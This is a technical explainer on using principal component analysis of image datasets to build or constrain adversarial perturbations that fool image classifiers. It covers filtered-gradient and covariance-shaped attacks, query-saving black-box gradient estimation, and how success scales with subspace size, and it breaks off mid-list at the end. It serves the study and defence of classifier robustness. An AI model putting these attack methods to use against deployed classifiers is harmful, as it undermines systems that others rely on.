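# Principal component analysis of images as a basis for adversarial perturbations

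## What are the principal components of images, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which data vary most, called principal components. For a collection of images, each component is a pattern of light and dark, such as "bright at the top, dark at the bottom", and adding the patterns to the average image in the right amounts rebuilds any image in the collection. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, give a wrong answer. PCA dates from Karl Pearson's work of 1901, and researchers first reported adversarial perturbations of deep neural networks in 2013. Some attacks build the perturbation out of principal components, and some defences look for it in those components.

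### From pixels to components

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour image in the research dataset CIFAR-10, for example, has 32 by 32 pixels and three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in total. Listing these numbers in a fixed order gives a vector x with d = 3,072 entries. The image is therefore a point in d-dimensional space, and a dataset of n images is a cloud of n points.

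PCA describes the shape of that cloud. The first step is centring: compute the mean image μ and subtract it from every image. The centred images then become the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns, and the covariance matrix is

C = XᵀX / n

The entry of C in row i and column j is positive when pixel values i and j tend to lie above their averages together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the vectors of length 1 that C stretches or shrinks without turning:

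C vᵢ = λᵢ vᵢ, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the images along vᵢ. The first component, v₁, has at least as much variance as any other direction, and each later component has at least as much as any other direction at right angles to all the components before it. Dividing λᵢ by the sum of all eigenvalues gives the share of variance that component i explains. The components with the largest eigenvalues are called leading, and those with the smallest are called trailing. A principal subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a chosen group of components, usually the first k.

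For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The first principal component is (1, 1)/√2, in which both pixels brighten together, and its variance is 1.9. The second is (1, −1)/√2, in which one pixel brightens as the other darkens, and its variance is 0.1. Shared brightness therefore explains 95% of the total variance, and contrast between the pixels explains 5%.

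Software often computes principal components from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the data matrix, X = USVᵀ, rather than from the covariance matrix. Here U and V have orthogonal columns of length 1, and S holds the singular values sᵢ on its diagonal. If the data are centred, C = XᵀX/n = VS²Vᵀ/n, so the columns of V are the principal components and λᵢ = sᵢ²/n. Without centring, the columns of V are the eigenvectors of C + μμᵀ, which can differ from the principal components. Pixel values are never negative, so the mean image is a long vector. The first singular vector of uncentred data therefore points roughly towards the mean image, and all later ones are orthogonal to that first vector.

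A sample of n images has at most n − 1 components with nonzero variance. Neighbouring eigenvalues far down the list are nearly equal, and when two components have equal variance, any rotation of them serves equally well. The 100th component of natural image patches therefore depends heavily on which patches were sampled. The subspace spanned by the first 100 components is much more stable, which is a good reason to work with groups of components and to read little into single ones.

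### Why the leading components of photographs are smooth

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, because most of a photograph consists of surfaces and few pixels lie on an edge. This correlation depends very little on position, so two adjacent pixels on the left of the frame correlate about as much as two on the right. Statisticians call this stationarity, or translation invariance.

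Together, the two properties nearly determine the principal components. If the covariance of two pixels depends only on the offset between them, multiplying a sine wave by the covariance matrix replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same symmetric weights everywhere. The result is the same wave with a different amplitude, so the wave is an eigenvector of the matrix. Its eigenvalue measures how strongly that frequency is present in the images. In natural images, the power at a frequency is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, so low-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues and high-frequency waves have the smallest.

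The argument is exact only for infinitely large images, because real images have borders. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) tested how well it holds for small images by computing the Fourier coefficients (the amounts of each wave) of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Most coefficients closely followed a bell curve, and the covariance matrix of 32 randomly chosen squared coefficients was close to diagonal, as the theory predicts. The same test on fractal noise, cloudy random patterns that depict nothing, gave very similar results. Random patterns whose power at each frequency matches that of a set of photographs have the same covariance matrix, and so the same principal components. The components capture the smoothness of photographs but not how edges are arranged into objects.

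Studies from the early 1990s had found the same shapes by experiment. Baddeley and Hancock (1991), in *A statistical analysis of natural images matches psychophysically derived orientation tuning curves*, used a neural network to extract components from real-world images. The first was a Gaussian, a soft blob. The next were horizontal and vertical derivative patterns, light on one side and dark on the other, followed by higher derivatives with more alternations. Hancock, Baddeley and Smith (1992), in *The principal components of natural images*, reported that the results for natural images do not depend on scale. But the components of printed text images changed strongly with scale, and one of them responded to the gaps between words.

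In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) computed the principal components of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after cropping each image to its main object and shrinking it to 40 by 40 pixels, or 4,800 numbers. The first component separates bright images from dark ones and explains about 24% of the variance. The second contrasts dark objects on bright backgrounds with bright objects on dark ones. The third contrasts the top of the image with the bottom, the fourth contrasts orange tints with sky blue, and the fifth contrasts left with right. Together, these five explain about 40% of the variance. Later components have increasingly fine spatial detail, except the twelfth, which contrasts violet with green and explains 1.24%.

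After this steep start, the eigenvalues form a long tail. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), the eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 between ranks 11 and 200 fit a power law with exponent −1.35 (R² = 0.999), so a component at ten times the rank has about 1/22 of the variance. The exponent depends on the range of ranks in the fit. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) also reports a rough power law for celebrity faces and patches of ImageNet photographs. It notes that the variances of single pixels don't show this pattern, because they are comparable across the whole image. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) instead describes the decay on CIFAR-10 as exponential. The explicit power-law fit is better evidence for ranks 11 to 200, but it doesn't show how the remaining 2,872 eigenvalues fall.

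Components with little variance can still carry information useful for classification. The 2024 paper also split CIFAR-10 images into bands of components. Deep networks trained only on low-variance bands, which are imperceptible to the human eye, reached non-trivial accuracy.

### Faces and digits

Aligned images are not stationary. In a set of upright, centred portraits, one pixel nearly always falls on an eye and another on a cheek, so pixel statistics depend on position and the principal components are no longer plain waves. In *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces*, Turk and Pentland (1991) used these components to recognise people. They computed the eigenvectors of a set of face images, projected each new face onto the "face space" that these span, and compared faces by their coordinates there. Every pixel contributes to every component, so a component displayed as an image looks like a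 blurred, whole face, which the paper calls "a sort of ghostly face". It need not correspond to a single feature such as the nose or the ears.

Handwritten digits, like faces, are centered in the image, so their principal components resemble smeared digits and the differences between them. *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) reports that the first 40 components explain about 82% of the variance in a downsampled version of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Results from MNIST should be applied to photographs with caution, because so few dimensions hold most of the variation among digit images and because photographs lack these stroke-like components.

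Whole scenes fall somewhere in between. In Places365, a dataset of landscapes, streets and interiors, Alsallakh and colleagues found that horizontal bands dominate the top components, while vertical bands are fainter and often mixed with the orange-blue contrast.

### Three procedures with one name

So far, each observation has been either a whole image or a small patch. Researchers also apply PCA within a single image, and papers on adversarial perturbations use the term "the principal components" in all three cases.

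| | One observation is | Numbers per observation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA over a dataset | a whole image | 4,800 (40 × 40 × 3) | Alsallakh and colleagues, 50,000 ImageNet images |
| PCA over patches | a small square from an image | 363 (11 × 11 × 3) | Alsallakh and colleagues, 3.1 million patches |
| PCA over rows | one row of pixels in one image | 672 (224 × 3) | 224 rows of an ImageNet image |

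Patches need no resizing and are always plentiful. They are suited to studying local texture and the first layer of a neural network, whose filters cover areas of that size. In the patch analysis, the orange-blue contrast again explained more variance than the green-violet contrast. The colour filters of AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, largely follow these two axes.

The row version comes from *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* by Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), who used it to reduce computation. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so its full covariance matrix would have about 22.7 billion entries, although faster algorithms avoid the full matrix by finding only the leading components. Jere and colleagues took the 224 rows of one image as the data, obtained 224 components, and rebuilt the image from the first few and then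 from progressively more. Their procedure needs no dataset, but it yields different components for every image, and each component describes a pattern along a row. "The first 50 components" therefore means something different in their work than in a study of a whole dataset. Below, "components" refers to those of a dataset of whole images unless the text says otherwise.

### Adversarial perturbations

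A classifier takes an image x, returns a probability for each class, and chooses the class with the highest probability. Jere and colleagues define an adversarial sample x′ as an image whose distance from x is small, so that the two look alike to a person, but which the classifier gets wrong even though it gets x right. The difference δ = x′ − x is the adversarial perturbation. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

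Whether a perturbation is small depends on how its size is measured, usually by the L2 or L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest size that the attacker may use. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If all 3,072 values move that far, the L2 length is about 1.74 when values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Turning one value from fully off to fully on has an L2 length of only 1, but it is almost 32 times the L-infinity budget. Unlike the L-infinity norm, the L2 norm is the same whether one calculates it from changes in pixel values or from changes along the principal components.

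Most attacks start from the gradient. A loss function L measures how badly the classifier does on the true class, and its gradient g with respect to the image shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The perturbation δ moves each pixel value by the full budget ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss. For a small step, the loss changes by about g·δ, where g is the gradient, and no other perturbation within the L-infinity budget makes this product larger. The product equals ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so thousands of tiny increases add up to a large one.

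Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies FGSM repeatedly in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time. After each step, it moves any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range back to the nearest allowed value. PGD is slower than FGSM but usually much stronger, because it accounts for changes in the gradient along the way. Other methods don't set a budget in advance. For example, the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to reach the desired wrong class.

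All of this requires the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send the model inputs, called queries, and see its outputs, which are sometimes all the probabilities and sometimes just the winning class. One way to avoid queries is to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the target. The attack works if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Transfer also covers perturbations made without any model, such as patterns derived from image statistics alone.

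### Why combine the two

Principal components give an attacker a smaller space to search. An attacker can estimate a classifier's gradient from its outputs by nudging the image both ways along each pixel value, but with 150,528 pixel values this takes 301,056 queries per estimate. Nudging along 500 principal components instead takes 1,000. This helps only if a perturbation built from those 500 components can still fool the classifier within the budget.

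The other advantage of using leading components is that the changes follow the variation of real images. Photographs differ in overall brightness, tint and broad shading, and a perturbation built from leading components alters these properties, whereas trailing components add a fine grain that photographs contain only faintly. Researchers often describe this in terms of the data manifold, the curved, low-dimensional set near which natural images are assumed to lie. A principal subspace is at best a flat approximation to it. For example, if two photographs show the same street with a car on the left in one and on the right in the other, their average lies in any flat subspace that contains them both, but it shows two transparent cars, which an ordinary photograph of the street would not.

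## How is a perturbation restricted to principal components or shaped by them?

An attacker can use principal components to restrict a perturbation or to shape it. A restricted perturbation changes the image only along a chosen group of components. Shaping allows changes along every component but penalizes them heavily along components where images vary little. Both methods start from the gradient g of the loss and add one matrix multiplication to an ordinary white-box attack.

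### Projecting the gradient

Let V be the matrix whose k columns are the chosen components. Every perturbation in their subspace has the form δ = Vz, where the vector z lists how far to move along each component. The formula omits the mean image because δ is a difference between two images.

For a small step, the loss rises by about

g·δ = g·(Vz) = (Vᵀg)·z

so Vᵀg is the gradient with respect to z. The columns of V have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, which means that δ is exactly as long as z. Under an L2 budget ε, the best z therefore points along Vᵀg, and multiplying by V turns it back into pixels:

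δ = ε · VVᵀg / ‖Vᵀg‖

The matrix VVᵀ projects g onto the subspace, removing the part at right angles to it. This matrix is as large as the full covariance matrix, but there is no need to build it, because multiplying g first by Vᵀ and then by V gives the same result. For a full-size ImageNet input and 500 components, this takes about 150 million multiplications, which a modern processor does in a fraction of a second.

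Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) derived this construction in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* and named it the filtered gradient attack. Their derivation works for any set of patterns of length 1 at right angles to each other, so V can also hold Fourier waves or wavelets (short, localised waves). When V holds the leading principal components, the perturbation is smoother than usual.

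### The original test of the filtered gradient attack

Most of the paper by Shaham and colleagues tests whether defences that simplify an image before classification can remove an adversarial perturbation. They used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and classified them with a trained Inception-v3 network, which they did not retrain. For each defence they chose the settings that worked best against an attacker who knows the network but not the defence.

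They used two versions of PCA, both computed separately for each image and colour channel rather than across a whole dataset. The first treats each row of pixels as an observation, much as Jere and colleagues did later, and rebuilds the image from 36 components. The second cuts the image into patches of 13 by 13 pixels and keeps 13 of the 169 possible components.

Simplifying an image also removes detail that the classifier needs. The table shows the share of unattacked images that two networks classified correctly after each treatment.

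| Treatment | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.967 |
| Soft-thresholding (shrinking small wavelet coefficients) | 0.911 | 0.941 |
| Coarse wavelet approximation | 0.901 | 0.933 |
| JPEG compression | 0.883 | 0.912 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.855 | 0.890 |
| PCA over rows, 36 components | 0.796 | 0.853 |
| PCA over patches, 13 components | 0.730 | 0.811 |

The two PCA treatments reduced accuracy the most on both networks. On Inception-v3, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points with PCA over rows and by almost 23 with PCA over patches. Keeping more components would reduce this loss but let more of the perturbation through. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports the same trade-off for classifiers trained on principal components.

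Shaham and colleagues made perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested them on Inception-v4. Neither PCA nor low-pass filtering was a good defence against FGSM, iterated FGSM or Carlini–Wagner attacks in this test, although small perturbations barely transferred anyway. When they made and tested the perturbations on the same network, JPEG compression was mostly the best defence, but PCA over patches and soft-thresholding worked better against large FGSM perturbations.

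The last test, in which the attacker also knows the defence, used the filtered gradient attack. The attacker computes the gradient at the original image, applies the defence's smoothing to it, takes the sign of every entry, and adds ε times the result to the image. Shaham and colleagues compared this with an existing method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which smooths the image before computing the gradient but does not smooth the gradient itself. JPEG was the most effective defence against both attacks. They plotted the accuracies as curves and gave no separate numbers for PCA.

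If the defence projects the image onto a fixed subspace and then classifies it, the chain rule gives the gradient of the combined system as VVᵀg, with g computed at the projected image. The filtered gradient attack applies the projection but computes g at the wrong point, while BPDA computes g at the projected image but omits the projection. An attacker who computed g at the projected image and then projected it would have the exact gradient. This result does not carry over directly to PCA over a single image, because the components change with the image. If its description is taken literally, the filtered gradient attack as tested even takes its components from the gradient, because it applies the whole smoothing procedure to the gradient.

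### Why signs and clipping leave the subspace

The filtered gradient is a perturbation inside the chosen subspace, but the attack that Shaham and colleagues tested then takes the sign of each entry, which moves the perturbation out of that subspace.

The signs come from the L-infinity budget, as in FGSM, and aren't needed under an L2 budget. For a linear classifier, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) defines the best perturbation as the one within the budget that has the largest dot product with the weights. Under an L2 budget, this perturbation is parallel to the weights.

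Take an image of two pixels, and let the subspace be the line through (0.6, 0.8). The projected gradient lies on this line. Its signs are (1, 1), which does not:

(1, 1) = 1.4 · (0.6, 0.8) + 0.2 · (0.8, −0.6)

The second term is at right angles to the line and holds 2% of the squared length. In a real image, the share outside the subspace can be much larger, up to 36% of the sign pattern's squared length if the entries of the projected gradient follow a bell curve around zero. Taking the sign of a sine wave gives a square wave, and 19% of its power is at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of the original frequency.

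Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, met this problem when they restricted PGD to chosen cosine waves. They note that the sign operation moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies, so their L-infinity perturbations are not strictly confined to the chosen waves, while their L2 perturbations are. They kept the sign operation for compatibility with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. If a "low-frequency" or "leading-component" perturbation made with signs fools a classifier, the part outside the chosen subspace may have helped. One can check by projecting the finished perturbation onto the subspace and classifying the image again.

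Clipping has a similar effect. Suppose the perturbation is (0.06, 0.08) and the second pixel has the value 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. That pixel can rise by only 0.05, so clipping gives (0.06, 0.05), which is off the line. Saving the image also moves the perturbation slightly out of the subspace spanned by the chosen components, because it rounds every value to one of 256 levels. For a CIFAR-10 image, the rounding errors have a combined L2 length of about 0.06.

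### Keeping a perturbation in its subspace

The simplest remedy is to use an L2 budget and omit the sign operation. Each step adds a multiple of VVᵀg, and if the total perturbation exceeds the budget, the attacker scales it all down by the same factor. Sums and multiples of vectors in a subspace stay in that subspace, so the perturbation does too, unless pixels have to be clipped at black or white.

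Shrinking also works for pixel limits. In the clipping example, multiplying the whole perturbation by 0.625 gives (0.0375, 0.05), which is within the limit and stays on the line. But the first pixel changes less than it could, and in a large image a single white pixel can limit the size of the entire perturbation.

To waste less, the attacker can project onto the subspace, clip to the pixel limits, and repeat both steps until the result barely changes. Starting from (1, 1) with a limit of 1 per pixel, the first projection gives (0.84, 1.12), which exceeds the limit. Clipping gives (0.84, 1), the next projection gives (0.78, 1.04), and the sequence settles at (0.75, 1), which is on the line and within the limit. For a gradient of (0.6, 0.8), this point raises the loss by 1.25, against 1.4 for the sign pattern, so staying on the line reduces the effect by 11%. With more components, no simple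 formula gives the best perturbation that lies in the subspace and within the pixel limits, although linear programming can find it for a linear classifier.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, put the restriction inside the loss function. Their attack computes the loss on the image plus the filtered perturbation, so every gradient is computed through the filter, and it applies the filter again at the end. The filter keeps chosen cosine waves, but a projection onto principal components could replace it.

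An attack can succeed much more often if it respects its limits at every step rather than only at the end. In *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured this for two limits, one on the sum of all absolute changes and one on the change to any single value. Projecting onto both limits after each step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping a finished perturbation. Clipping at the end discards part of the perturbation, whereas an attack that meets the limit early can make the same amount of change elsewhere. Their experiments don't involve PCA, so the 88-point figure doesn't carry over, but the reason for it applies to any restriction.

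### The gradient share

Even a perfectly executed restriction has a price, because the gradient usually has a part outside the subspace. The gradient share measures how much of it lies inside:

ρ = ‖Vᵀg‖ / ‖g‖

ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the subspace. To first order, restricting the perturbation to the subspace does not weaken it if ρ = 1, and no small step within the subspace changes the loss if ρ = 0. For a group of components, ρ² is the sum of their squared shares, and the squared shares of all d components add up to 1.

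Suppose the classifier is linear near the image. Let m be the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds a rival's, and let g now be the negative gradient of that margin. A perturbation δ closes the gap when g·δ = m. The shortest such perturbation has L2 length m/‖g‖ if it can point in any direction, and m/‖Vᵀg‖ if it must stay in the subspace. The restriction therefore multiplies the required L2 size by 1/ρ, where ρ = ‖Vᵀg‖/‖g‖, or, at a fixed L2 size, multiplies the achievable change in the margin by ρ.

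Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give this result for linear classifiers and any subspace, as a step in a proof about random subspaces. Their formula applies to one rival class at a time. With many classes, the nearest rival within the subspace may differ from the nearest rival overall. The smallest perturbation within the subspace can therefore be less than 1/ρ times the size of the unrestricted one, where ρ is computed for the nearest rival overall, but never more.

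Deep networks are only approximately linear, and the approximation is less reliable for a restricted perturbation because it has to be larger. The rule is still a useful guide. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks with random subspaces and measured perturbation sizes that were on average within 10% of a prediction based on flat boundaries between classes.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, measured how much larger perturbations become when they are restricted to smooth patterns. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet images with all 150,528 dimensions and with only the 2,352 lowest-frequency cosine waves, which is 1/64 of the dimensions. Both versions fooled the classifier every time. The restriction raised the mean squared change from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵, which made the perturbations about 1.58 times as long. If the network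 were linear near each image, this would mean that the part of the gradient inside the subspace has about 0.63 of the gradient's full length. For a random subspace of the same dimension, that fraction would be about 0.125, and perturbations would have to be eight times as long as unrestricted ones. The cosine waves closely resemble the leading principal components of photographs, but Guo and colleagues did not use PCA, and they obtained the 1.58 figure from one network and one attack.

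The share of the gradient that lies in the first 500 components also varies between images and between steps of an iterated attack, so a single value for it can only be an average.

### Shaping by the covariance matrix

Restriction treats all the chosen components alike and cuts off the rest completely. Shaping instead measures each change against the natural spread of the images. The Mahalanobis length of a perturbation is

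M(δ) = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = √(Σᵢ (vᵢ·δ)² / λᵢ)

where the Σ in Σ⁻¹ is the covariance matrix (C in the first section) and Σᵢ means a sum over components. Each component counts in units of its own standard deviation, √λᵢ. A change of 5 along a component with standard deviation 10 has Mahalanobis length 0.5, but along a component with standard deviation 0.5 it has length 10.

To find the best perturbation under a limit τ on this length, rescale the space so that every component has variance 1. The rescaled perturbation is u = Σ^(−1/2)δ, and its ordinary length equals M(δ). In these coordinates the product g·δ becomes (Σ^(1/2)g)·u, so the best u points along Σ^(1/2)g. Undoing the rescaling multiplies by Σ^(1/2) once more:

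δ = τ · Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

The best step is therefore proportional to Σg. Shaping multiplies the gradient's coefficient along each component by that component's variance λᵢ, whereas restriction multiplies it by 1 or 0. On CIFAR-10, variance falls about 22-fold from rank 20 to rank 200, so shaping weakens the gradient's coefficient at rank 200 by the same factor relative to rank 20. The resulting step often lies close to a principal subspace, even though no components are explicitly removed.

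Since Σ = XᵀX/n, Σg is also a weighted sum of the centred images in the dataset, in which an image has a large weight if it lines up strongly with the gradient. The perturbation is therefore a blend of real images, some with reversed sign. Summing the images is also the practical way to compute the perturbation, since the attacker never needs the full covariance matrix.

When there are fewer images than dimensions, some directions have no variance and Σ⁻¹ does not exist. At full size, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet leave at least 100,529 such directions. The formula Σg still works, but it makes no change in those directions. An attacker who wants to allow small changes there can add a constant c to every variance, which makes the step proportional to Σg + cg, a mixture of the shaped step and the plain gradient.

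*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) presents a theoretical model in which vulnerability to adversarial perturbations comes from a mismatch between the Mahalanobis distance of the data and the L2 distance of the attacker. In the simplest case, two classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ but different means. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the means. It relies heavily on components with little variance, because a small shift along them is strong evidence about the class, and an attacker can exploit this with a perturbation of small L2 length. Multiplying the weights by Σ cancels the Σ⁻¹, so the shaped step runs parallel to the line between the class means.

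### Covariance-shaped budgets in earlier work

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, used Mahalanobis budgets to train classifiers, but on data about malware, credit applications and spam accounts. Features in such data depend on each other. For instance, a credit applicant's number of dependents is correlated with age, and a perturbation that ignores the correlation describes an implausible person. They also proved that if the data are Gaussian, limiting a perturbation's Mahalanobis length guarantees a minimum value for its probability density.

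Their attack follows the ordinary gradient g instead of taking the step Σg, and shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor whenever its Mahalanobis length exceeds the limit. The covariance matrix therefore affects how far the perturbation may go, but a single step still points in the direction of g. With an L2-type limit, the largest possible g·δ is τ√(gᵀΣg), which the step Σg achieves. This optimal value appears in the paper's appendix, in a proof about certified robustness.

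The method helped on Erdemir and colleagues' data. A detector of malicious PDF files stopped 11.1% of an automated attack's evasion attempts after ordinary training, 87.4% after training with an L2 budget, and 92.9% after training with a Mahalanobis budget. For spam accounts, the average squared Mahalanobis length of the perturbations fell from 2.1 to 1.28. Erdemir and colleagues computed the covariance from the harmless class alone, so the budget favoured changes that are common among harmless files and accounts. They make no such claim for images, and they accept that equal limits on all pixels often produce changes that people can't see. The paper is good evidence for using covariance to set a budget, but only weak evidence that doing so would bring the same gains with photographs.

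### A worked example

In this example, images have three principal components, with variances 100, 9 and 0.25. Near one image, the margin shrinks by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 per unit of movement along the three components, so g = (0.2, 0.6, 1.5). The margin at that image is 3, and each perturbation in the table reduces it to zero.

| Method | Change along components 1, 2 and 3 | L2 size | Mahalanobis length |
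|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 size, no restriction | 0.23, 0.68, 1.70 | 1.84 | 3.40 |
| Smallest L2 size, first two components | 1.50, 4.50, 0 | 4.74 | 1.51 |
| Smallest L2 size, first component only | 15, 0, 0 | 15 | 1.50 |
| Smallest Mahalanobis length | 7.69, 2.08, 0.14 | 7.97 | 1.07 |

The length of g is √2.65, or about 1.63, so the unrestricted perturbation has size 3/1.63, or about 1.84. Most of it lies along the third component, where the change of 1.70 is 3.4 times that component's standard deviation of 0.5.

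Restricting the perturbation to the first two components leaves a gradient of (0.2, 0.6) with length 0.63. This is 0.63/1.63 = 0.39 of the full gradient's length, so the perturbation has to be 2.57 times as long as an unrestricted one. With the first component alone, the fraction falls to 0.12 and the required length rises to 15, about eight times the unrestricted length.

For the shaped perturbation, multiplying each entry of g by its variance gives Σg = (20, 5.4, 0.375). The dot product of this vector with g is 7.80, so the attacker scales it by 3/7.80 to close the margin. The resulting perturbation moves the three components by 0.77, 0.69 and 0.29 standard deviations. It is more than four times as long as the unrestricted perturbation in L2 terms, but less than a third as long in Mahalanobis terms. Its Mahalanobis length is also shorter than that of both restricted perturbations, because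 it spreads the change over all three components.

In this example, the first two components explain 99.8% of the variance but hold only 15% of the squared length of the gradient. An attacker who chose them for their explained variance would lose most of what changes the classifier's output. The variances depend only on the images, but the gradient share also depends on the classifier and must be measured on it.

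## How small can the subspace be before attacks fail?

There is no fixed number of dimensions below which attacks fail. A smaller subspace usually contains less of the gradient, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation, and the attack fails once that perturbation exceeds the allowed size. Random subspaces show how quickly this happens when the directions have no special relation to the classifier. Principal components strengthen an attack only if they work better than a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

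### The random baseline

Suppose an image has d values and the attacker picks k random directions, all at right angles to each other. On average, these directions contain k/d of the gradient's squared length, because the shares along a full set of d such directions add up to 1. The fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace, ρ, is therefore about √(k/d). If the classifier is roughly linear, the shortest successful perturbation within the subspace is about √(d/k) times as long in the L2 norm as the shortest one without that restriction.

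Keeping 1% of the dimensions gives ρ ≈ 0.1, so the perturbation must be ten times as long as an unrestricted one to have the same effect. With 500 random directions in an ImageNet input of 150,528 values, ρ is about 0.058 and the perturbation must be 17 times as long. With a single random direction, it must be 388 times as long, which explains why ordinary noise rarely fools a classifier at sizes where adversarial perturbations succeed.

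Fawzi and colleagues proved that this rule also holds for curved class boundaries, provided that they are flat enough. The condition becomes stricter as the subspace shrinks, because the perturbation must be longer and the boundary curves further away from a flat one over that distance. At 1% of the dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the length of the shortest unrestricted perturbation. The networks they tested still followed the rule closely at 1%, but chance affected the results more for small images than for large ones. The standard deviation was 34% of the predicted length on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about 8, and 6% for one of the ImageNet networks.

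### How success depends on budget and dimension

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured success rates instead of perturbation lengths. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image they usually picked k of the d pixel values at random and ran PGD on only those values, with a range of budgets. They counted every misclassified image as a success, including images the network already got wrong without an attack.

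For each k, this gives a curve of success against the budget ε. The curves for different k nearly coincide after a rescaling of the budget:

success ≈ G(ε · (k/d)^(1/q)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the norm of the budget, and G is an increasing function that depends on the network and the data but not on k. An L2 budget has q = 2, which gives the square root from the previous section. An L-infinity budget has q = 1, so the effective budget is proportional to k.

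| Share of pixel values kept | Effective L2 budget | Effective L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ε | ε |
| 25% | 0.5 ε | 0.25 ε |
| 10% | 0.32 ε | 0.1 ε |
| 1% | 0.1 ε | 0.01 ε |
| 0.1% | 0.032 ε | 0.001 ε |

Godfrey and colleagues report that success dropped markedly only when k fell below about 10% of d. Their formula contains no threshold, so this figure should not be taken as a general one. An attacker with a far larger budget than necessary can give up most of the dimensions before success starts to fall, but with a barely sufficient budget, success falls as soon as dimensions are removed.

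The exponent follows from a linear classifier with score w·x + b. If the attacker may change only a set S of k of the d pixel values, the best perturbation with p-norm ε changes the score by ε‖w_S‖_q, where w_S contains the weights for the chosen values. The q-th power of that norm is the sum of |wᵢ|^q over S, which is on average k/d of the sum over all pixel values. Taking the q-th root gives (k/d)^(1/q). Under an L-infinity budget, for example, every chosen value moves by ε and the effects add up, so 1% of the values produce about 1% of the effect.

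At p = 1 the exponent 1/q is zero, so the formula would predict that dimension makes no difference. The averaging argument fails here because the best L1 perturbation of a linear classifier changes only the pixel value with the largest weight. Its effect depends on the largest weight among the chosen values, which does not grow in proportion to the number of values. If the weights for an MNIST image follow a bell curve, the largest of 78 random weights is typically about 77% as large as the largest of all 784. The formula also broke down somewhat at p = 1 in the experiments.

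### Pixel subsets and patterns that cover the image

The L2 rule applies to random subspaces of any orientation, because rotating the axes does not change L2 lengths. The L-infinity rule is narrower because, as Godfrey and colleagues point out, their derivation for norms other than L2 requires a subspace made up of individual pixel values. A principal component of whole images changes nearly every pixel, so the factor k/d does not apply to it.

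With an L-infinity budget ε, a perturbation of k pixel values has an L2 length of at most ε√k, whereas a pattern that covers all d pixel values in the image can reach ε√d. If an attacker is restricted to a random subspace of such patterns with 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet input, and the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, the attack can achieve at most 12.5% of the unrestricted effect on a linear classifier. Scaling the projected gradient until its largest entry reaches ε achieves about 2.8%. Both figures are well above the 1% that a random choice of pixel values would give.

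### A guarantee based on the gradient share

The scaling law describes an average over random subspaces. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) proves a lower bound on the fooling rate that holds for any subspace, including one the attacker has chosen well. The classifier assigns one of two classes by the sign of a function f. The fooling rate is the fraction of images with positive f for which some perturbation in the subspace, with L2 length at most ε, makes f negative.

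Let D(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which would be the distance from the image to the boundary if f were linear. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The gradient share is at least α for all but a fraction δ of the images.
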